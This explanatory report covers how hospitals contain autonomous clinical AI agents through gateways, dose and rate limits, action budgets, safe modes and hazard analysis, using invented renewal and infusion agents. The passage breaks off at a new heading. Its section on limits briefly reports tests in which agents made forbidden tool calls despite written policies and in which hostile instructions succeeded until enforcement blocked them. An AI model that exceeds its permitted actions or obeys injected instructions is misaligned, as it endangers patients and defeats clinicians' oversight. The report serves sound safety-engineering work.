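# Containment and Safe Modes for Autonomous AI Agents in Clinical Care

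## What clinical agents do and what containment means

A clinical agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps in patient care, such as ordering a drug, messaging a patient or changing a device setting, without a person approving each step. Containment means the measures, outside the agent's own judgment, that limit the harm it can do when it is wrong. Examples include a ceiling on the dose it can order, an automatic switch to a more restricted mode when its data stop arriving, and a barrier that keeps its mistakes from reaching other systems.

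Hospitals need containment because clinical software has started to take actions instead of only giving advice. When a program only suggests a treatment, a clinician reads the suggestion and can reject it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter of a governance guide for academic medical centers, compares that clinician to a circuit breaker. An agent acts without a clinician reviewing each step, but most hospitals wrote their AI rules for software that only gives advice.

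### How a clinical agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes in text and produces more of it. The model cannot open a record or operate a pump by itself. Ordinary software around it supplies a task, part of the patient's record and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the software can run, such as "write a prescription", with blanks for the drug, the dose and the duration. The model produces a plan and then a request to run one tool with the blanks filled in. The software runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model produces its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

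Suppose a patient asks for more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. The agent retrieves the medication list, recent blood pressures and the last kidney tests, which are fourteen months old. It might then order a new test, renew the drug for 30 days instead of 90, and message the patient to explain why. Each of those three tool calls changes something outside the model, but each is a written request before it is carried out. A hospital can therefore put a *gateway* between the request and the action. The gateway is separate software that every agent action must pass through, and it enforces limits on those actions. It can refuse a request regardless of the reasoning that produced it.

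Two invented examples illustrate the engineering. The *renewal agent* renews and adjusts prescriptions through the health record of a large health system. The *infusion agent* sets the rate of a ward patient's insulin infusion every five minutes to keep glucose within a range that a physician has chosen. It uses a glucose sensor and the notes in the chart, so it can allow for a missed meal or a new steroid prescription.

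### Advice, action with approval, action without approval

Under *advice*, the software produces a summary or recommendation, and a clinician takes any action that follows. Under *action with approval*, it prepares the finished order or message, which takes effect once a clinician accepts it. Under *action without approval*, it carries out the step itself, and people may or may not review it afterwards. Only a system that acts without approval is a clinical agent in the strict sense.

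Safety researchers use "human in the loop" when a person approves each action and "human on the loop" when a person monitors from a distance. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) compares the human on the loop to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) uses "human out of the loop" for agents that run with little or no live oversight.

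The levels are more similar than they look. Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022) reviewed ten systems that calculate how much intravenous fluid a patient needs in *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*. They found that a system that advises can use almost the same algorithm as one that acts. A developer converts one into the other by connecting a sensor or a pump, or by removing the approval step. Likewise, the renewal agent is the same program with or without an "approve" button.

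Required approval can also become a formality over time. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a clinician who has accepted 200 recommendations in a row without incident will review the next one less carefully, and someone who clicks "approve" in under five seconds is not exercising meaningful oversight. A rejection rate near zero may mean that the software is very good or that clinicians are not reading its recommendations.

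Autonomy also depends on who sets the goal. Avital and colleagues use a four-step scale. At step one, a person controls everything. At step two, a clinician sets the target and the device pursues it. At step three, the device sets the target, and at step four it also chooses the type of therapy and when to start or stop. None of the ten fluid systems got past step two. The infusion agent is also at step two, since a physician sets the glucose range. The renewal agent ranks well above it because it picks new doses and determines whether a treatment continues, even though its work sounds more clerical.

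### What is in use in late 2026

All of these arrangements are in use, for different kinds of work. In one example of advice, UCSF Health in San Francisco began a pilot of OpenAI's ChatGPT in early September. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Joins Epic at UCSF to Cut Doc Time*, reports that ChatGPT summarizes patient data inside the hospital's record system, which is made by Epic, a large American health-record software company.

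AI systems that handle prescriptions have started with doctors approving each one. Utah now lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the state's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, also began with physicians reviewing every order and is designed to drop that review in stages; the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September.

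So far, agents that act without approval mostly do administrative work. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes agents in production that start on their own and send prior authorization requests, which ask an insurer to agree to pay for a treatment. It also describes inbox tools that in some configurations send replies to patients. Even administrative work can harm patients, since a wrong request reaches the insurer before anyone in the hospital sees it. The reach of such agents is also growing. Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that Epic's agents gained the ability in October to perform tasks in other companies' applications.

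The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet authorized an AI agent to work autonomously alongside clinicians. In September 2026, ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, chose teams for a four-year program to build what would be the first FDA-authorized clinical agent, for heart failure. Hospitals may be running more agents than they know of. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a survey of 250 US health care leaders, 72% of whom said staff at least occasionally deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Imprivata, which ran the survey, sells access-control software, so it has an interest in the result.

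*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends that a person approve every clinical order and every change to the medication list. Both invented agents can place orders without that approval, so something else has to catch the bad ones.

### Why accuracy is not enough

The obvious candidate is a more accurate agent. Suppose the renewal agent handles 2,000 requests a day and gets 99.5% of them right. Ten renewals a day are then wrong. If an error takes two weeks on average to surface, because the patient feels nothing until a blood test or a fall, about 140 wrong prescriptions are in circulation at any time:

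errors in circulation = actions per day × error rate × days to discovery = 2,000 × 0.005 × 14 = 140

Accuracy affects only the middle term. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the safety variable that matters, and this delay grows as people supervise the agent less closely.

Fifty clinicians who each renewed 40 prescriptions a day at the same accuracy would also make ten errors a day, but their errors would vary, while one agent can repeat a single mistake for every patient who fits it. Suppose an update to the laboratory system renames the potassium field, and the agent treats the missing value as normal. Spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels, makes up 3% of requests, so 60 patients a day get it without a potassium check. If one in twenty of them has high potassium, the mistake puts three more patients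 in danger each day, or 42 in two weeks. The agent's overall accuracy would fall only from 99.5% to 99.35%, which hardly anyone would notice in a monthly report.

The infusion agent works faster. With 40 patients and a new rate for each every five minutes, it makes 11,520 decisions a day, and at 99.9% accuracy about 12 of them are wrong. Most of these errors do little harm, because the agent corrects them after the next reading, five minutes later. Errors with a persistent cause are much worse. If a sensor reads too high, every decision is wrong in the same direction, and the agent keeps giving insulin to a patient whose glucose is already low.

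It would help if agents reliably stopped when a task was beyond their ability. Goodman and Morgan think AI is much worse at this than at passing medical exams, and they note that companies may have little incentive to train for caution. For this reason, containment should not depend on the agent's own judgment.

### Why switching off can injure a patient

Somebody has to choose in advance what the pump will do if the infusion agent misbehaves and is switched off. If the pump stops too, a patient with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours, because intravenous insulin wears off quickly. If the pump continues at its last rate, a patient who then misses a meal may end up with severely low glucose.

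The harm is slower with the renewal agent. Patients run out of tablets, and abruptly stopping some drugs, including beta blockers and epilepsy drugs, is dangerous in itself. Other patients are partway through planned dose increases, and no clinician knows the next one is due. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle has a commercial interest in renewals, but gaps in treatment plainly do harm.

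Shutting down an agent also returns its work to staff all at once. At three minutes each, 2,000 requests a day would take 100 hours of staff time daily, and the hospital may have reassigned the people who used to handle them. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends rehearsing the shutdown, partly because a rehearsal can reveal that the backup plan relies on a role the hospital does not properly cover on nights and weekends.

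### The terms of containment

Designers therefore need an alternative to switching the agent off. A *safe state* is a condition of the patient and the pending work in which risk stays acceptable until a clinician takes over. The definition includes the patient because a halted pump may have no fault while the person attached to it gets worse. A *safe mode* is a restricted way of running the agent that keeps the patient in the safe state. *Fallback* is the automatic switch from normal running to a safe mode, and a *trigger* is the measured condition that starts it. A safe mode is temporary, so fallback leads to a *handover*, the transfer of the task to a named clinician with the information needed to continue it.

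Limits apply at all times. A *hard limit* is a bound that the agent cannot exceed or override. A *soft limit* produces a warning, which a user or the agent can override by giving a reason. An *action budget* caps the total number or clinical weight of actions in a given period, per patient or across all patients. It guards against orders that look acceptable individually but are dangerous together. *Isolation* is separation that keeps a fault in one agent from reaching other agents, records or devices.

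For the two invented agents, the settings might look like this (the numbers are illustrative, not clinical advice):

| | Renewal agent | Infusion agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Each patient has enough of the current medicine to last until a clinician reads the request | Glucose is far enough from both dangerous extremes to stay safe until the next bedside check |
| Safe mode | The agent issues only short supplies of unchanged prescriptions; a pharmacist handles the rest | The pump runs at a rate that a physician ordered in advance; a nurse measures glucose every hour |
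| Trigger | Dose increases reach twice their usual share of requests | No valid glucose reading for 15 minutes |
| Hard limit | No dose above the maximum in the hospital's drug list | No rate above 8 units an hour |
| Soft limit | Warning at any dose increase above 25% | Warning at any single change above 1 unit an hour |
| Action budget | One dose change per patient in 30 days; 100 a day for all patients | 80 units per patient in 24 hours |
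| Isolation | No access to pumps or other devices | No instructions from other agents |

Several safeguards together protect less than they seem to if a single fault can defeat them all, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Suppose the agent calculates an insulin dose from the patient's weight, and the gateway uses the same record entry to calculate the maximum insulin dose it will allow. A typing error that overstates the weight then produces an excessive dose and also raises the limit that should have blocked it.

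*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a failure in a test, such as disconnecting the glucose sensor, to see whether the system responds as designed. In a *silent trial*, the agent makes decisions on live cases, but the software records them without carrying them out. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### What closed-loop devices leave unsolved

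Medicine has faced this problem for decades with *closed-loop devices*, such as automated insulin pumps, which measure a patient variable and adjust treatment automatically. In the scheme Avital and colleagues describe, a sensor measures the variable, a controller compares it with a target, and an actuator such as a pump acts on the difference. An FDA workshop on these devices raised concerns about unreliable sensors, complacent clinicians and fading skills, all of which apply directly to agents. But a closed-loop device has one narrow task and takes in numbers, so engineers can specify how it should respond across the whole range of inputs and test it on thousands of simulated patients. An agent built on a language model has an open-ended task. For example, "manage this patient's renewals" may call for an order, a message or an urgent referral. The agent's input includes free text, and nobody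 can list everything a patient might write. Engineers also can't write a complete specification of correct behavior to test the agent against.

Some developers try to include a part whose behavior they can specify. Atman Health, one of the teams in the heart-failure program, uses a language model to interpret records and talk with patients, and leaves clinical decisions to a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria, according to the company statement *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026). According to ARPA-H, another team, Updoc, has a rules system that checks every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect. Engineers can test such rules much as they test a pump controller. The weak point is the model's reading of the record. If the model mistakes last year's potassium result for this week's, the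 system will apply the rules correctly to the wrong number.

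## Finding the hazards and choosing a safe state

A hospital has to know which of the agent's actions can injure a patient, and how fast, before it can set a limit or design a fallback. Two methods from safety engineering cover most of this work. The first comes from ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which the European Union recognizes under its device regulations. A manufacturer following it traces each hazard through to an injury and rates it by severity and probability. The second is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts use STPA to look for the circumstances in which an ordinary command becomes unsafe.

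### Listing what the agent can do

The analysis starts with a list of every action the agent can take. The hospital can make this list complete because the agent acts only through its tools. The renewal agent might have seven actions: renew a prescription unchanged, change a dose, stop a drug, decline a request, order a blood test, message the patient, and refer the request to a clinician. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* describes medication use as a continuous process that includes monitoring and deprescribing, the planned stopping of a drug. Ordering tests and stopping drugs therefore need as much attention as prescribing.

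The hazard list should be based on the agent's permissions rather than its product description. A British government workshop report, *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, warns that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a language model produces. If the agent's login lets it prescribe opioids, opioid prescriptions belong on the list, even if the developer intended it to prescribe only blood-pressure tablets.

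People who know the daily work should do the hazard analysis. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists (specialists who plan radiation doses) did the analysis, with comments from oncologists and therapists. They began before their clinic treated anyone on the new machine and kept revising the analysis through the machine's first year of use. A comparable team for the renewal agent would need a pharmacist, a prescriber and whoever maintains the link to the laboratory system.

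### Tracing hazard, hazardous situation and harm

ISO 14971 defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

Van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, sets out the risk analysis in four steps:

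1. Document the intended use and any misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee.
2. Identify the characteristics that affect safety, such as the accuracy of measurements or the security of data.
3. Identify the hazards and the sequences of events that lead from them to hazardous situations, both in normal running and when something is broken.
4. Estimate the risk of each hazardous situation.

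Teams often struggle to decide what counts as a "hazard". Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation* describes a software bug that makes a program display the wrong medication. The bug, the display and the medication all fit the official definition of a hazard. The consultancy suggests using the word only for the last step before the hazardous situation. In this example, the hazard is the wrong medication and the bug is a root cause.

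In the earlier example, a laboratory update renamed the potassium field. If the renewal agent then renews spironolactone for 90 days, the update is the root cause, and the hazard is a 90-day supply of a drug that raises potassium. The hazardous situation arises when a patient whose potassium is already high takes the tablets, and the harm is a dangerous heart rhythm.

Van Vroonhoven notes that an analyst can split the probability of harm, P, into the probability that the hazardous situation occurs (P1) and the probability that it then leads to harm (P2):

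P = P1 × P2

Suppose the agent normally misses the potassium check in one spironolactone renewal out of 100, and one patient in 20 has high potassium. P1 is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. If one in 50 patients whose high potassium is missed develops a dangerous rhythm before anyone notices, P2 is 0.02 and P is 0.00001, or one in 100,000 renewals. At 60 spironolactone renewals a day, the hospital would expect one such injury every four and a half years. After the update the agent misses every check, so P1 rises to 0.05 and the expected interval falls to about 17 days.

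The broken condition needs its own row in the analysis, because an average over both conditions would hide it. Each different harm also needs its own row. The ratings below use the levels in van Vroonhoven's sample chart, where severity runs from minor to fatal and probability from improbable to frequent. A manufacturer may choose other levels.

| Hazardous situation | Harm | Severity | Probability |
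|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with high potassium takes the drug; agent running normally | Dangerous heart rhythm | Fatal | Remote |
| Patient with high potassium takes the drug; potassium field renamed | Dangerous heart rhythm | Fatal | Occasional |
| Agent declines or delays a valid request, and the patient runs out | Fluid build-up, hospital admission | Major | Probable |

The last row is there because ISO 14971 covers more than worst cases. A less severe harm that happens often can pose a larger risk than a rare fatal one.

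The standard ranks the ways to reduce an unacceptable risk. The first choice is to design the system so that the hazardous situation cannot occur, for example by leaving spironolactone off the list of drugs the agent may renew. The second choice is a protective measure, such as a gateway rule that blocks the renewal when there is no recent potassium result. Warnings and instructions to users come last. The manufacturer then estimates the remaining risk and checks whether the measure has created new risks. For example, a rule that blocks renewals makes the situation in the bottom row of the table more likely.

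An analysis that lowers P2 because a pharmacist would catch a bad prescription may greatly overestimate the protection that the pharmacist's check provides. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on AI in pharmacies, points out that some pharmacies now use AI to screen orders and suppress alerts that it rates as low risk, and that staff may come to read the absence of an alert as confirmation that the order is correct.

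### The four questions of STPA

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to identify hazards, but they still need a way to find them. Older methods focus on parts that fail. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA also identifies unsafe interactions between parts that each work correctly. The potassium example is one such interaction. The laboratory system sends a correct result under its new name, and the agent follows its instructions for a missing value.

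The analyst first draws a control structure, a diagram of who sends commands to whom and what information comes back. The renewal agent sends prescriptions through the gateway to a pharmacy, which supplies the patient. Laboratory results, dispensing records and the patient's messages come back. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) then has the analyst ask four questions about each command. (In STPA, "hazard" means a dangerous state of the whole system, which is closer to the hazardous situation of ISO 14971.)

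| Is it harmful to ... | Answer for "renew spironolactone for 90 days" |
|---|---|
| leave the action out? | Yes, when the patient has three days of tablets left and no reason to stop |
| take the action? | Yes, when the patient's potassium is above the safe limit |
| take it too early, too late or out of order? | Yes, when the agent renews before the result of a potassium test it has just ordered comes back |
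| stop it too soon or continue it too long? | Not applicable, because a prescription is a single command with no duration |

The fourth question applies only to continuous actions. It matters a great deal for the infusion agent, because an insulin rate correctly raised for a meal becomes dangerous if it continues for hours afterwards. The *Handbook* advises checking every "not applicable", and here the check reveals a hazard in prescribing. Each prescription is a separate command, but an agent that keeps renewing spironolactone after the cardiologist wanted it stopped has still continued the treatment too long. The analyst records this under another action, as "stop a drug" given too late.

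The second question also has more than one answer when a command includes a number. The analyst considers cases where the action is never safe, where the amount is too large or too small, and where the change goes in the wrong direction. For a patient whose last potassium test was 14 months ago, a 90-day supply may be too much, even though a 30-day supply would have been fine.

Designers of automatic systems easily overlook the harm of inaction, because an agent that does nothing looks safe. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of harm in AI medical recommendations, includes a "do nothing" option so that researchers can measure this harm. A hospital can also measure the harm of not taking each action on its list.

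Each finding is a sentence with five parts: who acts, in which of the four ways, with what command, in what context, and leading to which hazard. An example is "The renewal agent issues a 90-day spironolactone renewal when the patient's potassium is above the safe limit [hazard 1: patient takes a drug that is unsafe for them]." The context has to be the patient's real condition. "When the agent wrongly believes that potassium is normal" would be a cause, and causes are identified in a later step. Negating the sentence gives a requirement: the agent must not issue the renewal when potassium is above the limit.

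The analyst then asks why the agent might do it anyway. One group of causes in the *Handbook* concerns a controller whose picture of the situation is wrong, and for the renewal agent all four versions are plausible:

- The information is incorrect, because the laboratory mixed up two samples.
- The information is correct, but the agent mistakes last year's result for this week's.
- The information never arrives, because the field has a new name.
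- The information does not exist anywhere in the record, because nobody asked whether the patient uses a salt substitute made of potassium.

A gateway rule that requires a recent potassium result would catch the second and third of these, provided the rule itself reads the date and the field correctly. It would miss the swapped sample and the salt substitute. The agent can also make the right decision without it being fully carried out. For example, it might cancel spironolactone in the record while the pharmacy's automatic refills continue.

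The two methods treat safeguards differently. Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard already exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails. Van Vroonhoven discourages estimating a device's risk as if a permanent part of its design, such as a built-in control, were missing. A team can use both methods by deciding from the STPA list what the gateway must block, then estimating the remaining risk with the gateway in place. The STPA list also records the reason for each rule, which helps when someone proposes deleting the rule.

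### What analyses of clinical software have found

Hospitals do lose track of those reasons. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, applied STPA to the rules that generate alerts in the US Department of Veterans Affairs' health record. Staff record the rationale for a rule when they approve it, but nothing links the rationale to the rule once it is running. Three or four people manage thousands of rules. They learn that a rule is broken mainly when a clinician chooses to report it. The detailed logs disappear after 30 days.

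Several of the failure scenarios in that report would affect a renewal agent directly. Under heavy load, the software can skip rule checks without notifying anyone, so a needed alert does not appear. An outside provider may code a drug differently, and the interaction check then misses it. A drug that a clinician types in as free text may trigger no alert at all. A language model can read free text, so the agent might notice that drug. But if the gateway that is supposed to check the agent relies on the coded medication list, it would still miss the drug.

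Sometimes the missing action is a person's. One unsafe action in *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025) is the health IT team's failure to create an alert for patients who have taken a drug for a certain time without the laboratory test that guidelines call for. If the renewal agent depends on that alert, the agent's hazard analysis has to include the IT team.

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, studied the interaction between a clinician and diagnostic AI. They found 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could cause them, including clinicians accepting the output without checking it or ignoring it altogether. They argue that ISO 14971 concentrates on risks that lead directly to patient harm and so misses many of the problems that arise when people work with AI. Their study leaves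 out data quality and faults in the algorithm, so it can only supplement a technical analysis.

*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of a radiotherapy machine that adapts treatment as it goes, found 108 ways that 21 control actions could be unsafe, or about five per action. At the same rate, the renewal agent's seven actions could be unsafe in about 36 ways. That is manageable for one drug, but the contexts change with each class of drug. None of these studies covers a language-model agent that acts without approval, so a hospital that deploys one will do much of this work for the first time.

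### Choosing the safe state

Knowing which actions are dangerous does not settle what should happen when the agent can no longer be trusted. Two quantities decide most of that. *Time to harm* is how long the patient stays safe if nobody does anything. Simply stopping the agent is acceptable if

time to harm > time to notice the problem + time for a clinician to take over

with some margin. A patient with ten days of tablets left is safe if the hospital notices the fault within a day and a pharmacist reads the request within two more. Norepinephrine, a drug that keeps up the blood pressure of patients in shock, wears off within minutes. If a nurse needs five minutes to reach the bed and restart the drug, the pressure may already have collapsed.

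The other quantity is *reversibility*, meaning how far, and for how long, staff can undo an action. They can cancel a wrong prescription until the pharmacy dispenses it. After that they have to reach the patient, and once the patient has taken the tablets they can only treat the effects. In a safe mode, the agent can keep some functions if staff can easily undo its mistakes, but it should take no new action of a kind they can't easily undo.

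The four basic options are to stop, hold the last setting, return to a preset, or continue with fewer functions. The table compares them for five tasks. The times are rough and vary between patients, and clinicians would have to set the actual values.

| Task | Time to harm if nothing is done | Can staff undo an action? | Stop | Hold the last setting | Return to a preset | Continue with fewer functions |
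|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewal | Days to weeks, while tablets last | Yes, until the pharmacy dispenses | Preferred for most requests | Nothing to hold; current prescriptions run on | No single dose suits everyone | For patients about to run out: short, unchanged supplies |
| Insulin infusion | Hours without insulin; possibly under an hour at too high a rate | Partly; glucose counteracts insulin | Dangerous, above all in type 1 diabetes | Dangerous if a false reading set the rate | Preferred: physician's rate, hourly glucose checks | Possible with a sound sensor: small changes only |
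| Infusion of a drug that raises blood pressure | Minutes | Mostly; the effect fades in minutes | Dangerous; pressure can collapse | Preferred: last rate from before the fault, with an alarm | Risky; doses differ widely between patients | Possible with a sound sensor: small changes only |
| Ventilator | Minutes | Settings yes, brain injury no | Fatal if the patient cannot breathe alone | Acceptable briefly in a stable patient | Preferred: backup settings chosen for this patient | Possible: oxygen changes within a narrow range |
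| Sorting urgent patient messages | Minutes to days; unknown until someone reads the message | Hardly, once a patient has waited too long | Dangerous; urgent messages sit in an unsorted queue | Useless for new messages | Helpful addition: a fixed notice with emergency numbers | Preferred: agent may move messages up, never down, and nurses read all of them |

Stopping is right for renewals because the patient already has the treatment at home. A pause doesn't affect the patient until the tablets run out, and nobody has to recall a prescription that was never issued. This holds only while someone works through the waiting requests. If one in ten of the 2,000 daily requests comes from a patient with less than three days' supply, staff have 200 urgent requests a day, or ten hours of work at three minutes each. Those patients can be given a short supply to cover the wait. How long a patient can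 safely wait also depends on the drug. Missing a week of a cholesterol tablet rarely matters, but missing a day or two of an epilepsy drug can bring on a seizure.

For the infusions and the ventilator, the agent's output is the treatment, so something has to keep running. Whether to hold the last setting or return to a preset depends on whether the last setting can be trusted. Insulin has a usable preset because a physician can order a cautious rate in advance and a nurse can check it every hour. A preset works badly for norepinephrine because one patient may need many times the dose of another. A recent rate that kept the pressure steady is a better guide than any standard figure, but it has to come from before the fault. If the pressure sensor had been reading too low for ten minutes, the latest rate would already be too high.

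No fixed infusion rate stays right for long. Chalumuri, Arabidarrehdor and colleagues (2024), in *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response*, write that closed-loop devices are limited by the people using them, the connections to sensors and actuators, and changes in the patient's body. A patient who starts to bleed, for example, needs a different rate. Gholami, Haddad and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation*, write that when the patient does not respond as expected, the system should alert a clinician to take over, as an autopilot alerts a pilot. The alert is necessary, but the pump still needs a setting for the minutes before the clinician arrives.

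Stopping an agent that sorts patient messages can be dangerous, even though the task looks administrative. Suppose the agent stops with 400 messages waiting, and two nurses each read 30 an hour. The last message waits nearly seven hours, and it may be about chest pain. One way to reduce the danger is to keep urgent problems out of the queue. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*, the protocol for a trial in heart patients, describes an AI system that cannot raise an alarm when a patient types something urgent. Staff review the logs once a day, which is far too slow for a heart attack. The researchers therefore tell patients beforehand not to rely on the AI for chest pain, fainting or having stopped an essential drug, and to contact their doctor or the emergency services instead. This protects patients only if they remember the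 instruction when they are frightened.

### What the analysis misses

The probabilities for a new agent are mostly guesses, though some relevant data exist. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs behind the software's most serious alerts and rated 42 of them (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. That rate should not be used as P1 for the renewal agent, because the outputs concerned different tasks and clinicians decided whether to follow them. They fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases.

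The hospital could collect its own data, but rare errors take a long time to rule out. If an agent makes no errors of a certain kind in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error. The renewal agent handles that many requests in 15 days, but it would need 500 days to handle 30,000 for spironolactone. An update to the model during that time could make the earlier cases irrelevant. Where the estimate is this weak, it is safer to assume the error will happen and set priorities by severity, time to harm and reversibility.

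Severity is easier to judge. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 ways an AI-written clinical summary can fail. Reviewers applied the list to 36 discharge summaries based on four real patients. By the second round, they agreed well on how severe each failure was and how easily a reader would detect it, but somewhat less on which kind of failure it was. This is encouraging, but the reviewers were judging finished documents, whereas people who analyze an agent before its release have to imagine the failures.

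Hospital staff will not imagine every hazard. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tested whether language models could help. They note that the analysis is slow and depends heavily on the experts' experience, so physicists, quality engineers and software developers used four models to generate possible failures of a radiotherapy planning system. A hospital could try to extend its own list this way, but its staff would still have to judge which suggestions are realistic.

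For an agent with an open-ended task, the list can never be complete. Leveson and Thomas describe their four categories of unsafe action as provably complete, but the proof covers only the ways a command can be unsafe, not the unlimited contexts in which it could be given. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (Revesai and Mushiri, 2026) sorts the failures of health care agents into seven groups, including tool misuse, memory failures and hallucination (plausible but false output). These groups can help a team that has run out of ideas to find more hazards.

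Revesai and Mushiri also stress that errors build up over many steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step task contains at least one error about 10% of the time. An analysis that examines one action at a time can miss this, and it can also miss sequences in which no single step is wrong. Suppose the renewal agent finds that a potassium test is overdue, orders one, and renews spironolactone for 30 days in the meantime. That is sensible once, but if the patient never goes for the test and the agent repeats this decision every month, the patient will have had twelve renewals after a year without a potassium test.

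## Limiting the size, number and speed of actions

An agent can renew spironolactone every month for a year while a potassium test is overdue, and each of the twelve renewals can look reasonable. The gateway can stop this by allowing only one renewal per missing test and sending the next request to a pharmacist. This limit works whatever the agent's error rate, and nobody has to work out why the agent keeps renewing.

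### Why limits belong in a gateway

A developer could write the limits into the agent's instructions, for example "never raise a dose by more than 25%." Language models usually, but not always, follow such instructions. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measures how often agents break a written policy in situations designed to make them do so. Without the policy, the agent made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of these situations. With the policy in its instructions, the model Claude Sonnet 5 still made them in 13% to 15%. A second model, trained to screen each call, let about 8% through.

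Ordinary program code can enforce a rule every time, if the rule can be written as code. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, checked each tool call from five language models against a formal policy before the call ran. Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls. With the check, none ran, and the agents' task success did not change significantly when they received a message naming the rule they had broken. A check that rejects every forbidden call necessarily prevents violations, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out, so the more useful finding is that the agents could still do their work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for agents answering questions about drug safety. Without enforcement, they made 40 unauthorized queries to an FDA database in 15 trials. With enforcement, the software blocked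 such queries, and the agents obtained the required approval and answered as accurately as before.

A check stops only what its rules describe. In another test, Sankar and colleagues cut the success rate of hostile instructions from 57.9% to 5.9%. The attacks that still succeeded presumably used calls that the policy allowed.

Limits on totals also need a gateway, because a health system may run many copies of the renewal agent at once, and each copy has only its own conversation as input. Even a copy that follows every instruction can't detect that the others have already changed 99 doses today. The gateway can keep the count because every order passes through it.

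The best-known case of protection left to software is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on its software. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out any programming errors that testing had missed. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

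The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner connect with the Therac-25 deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries, and nobody recognized the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. AECL eventually added a separate circuit to the Therac-25 that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after one pulse. As Leveson and Turner explain, such a circuit protects against a wide range of hardware and software faults, so its designers did not have to predict each one.

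A gateway is also software, so it is not equivalent to a mechanical interlock. Its value depends on how independent it is. It should be a separate program with its own copy of the limits and, where possible, its own source of data. The agent's credentials and network access must also make the gateway the only route to the record or the pump. Independence is easy to lose over time. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, written three decades after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

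For the infusion agent, the hospital can add a second limit by setting the maximum of 8 units an hour in the pump itself. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* (Bally, Thabit and colleagues, 2017) describes an insulin system built this way. A smartphone calculates the insulin rate, but the pump has its own function for suspending insulin when glucose is low, which works even when the phone is out of range. But both use the same glucose sensor, so a falsely high reading would defeat both.

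### Limits on a single action

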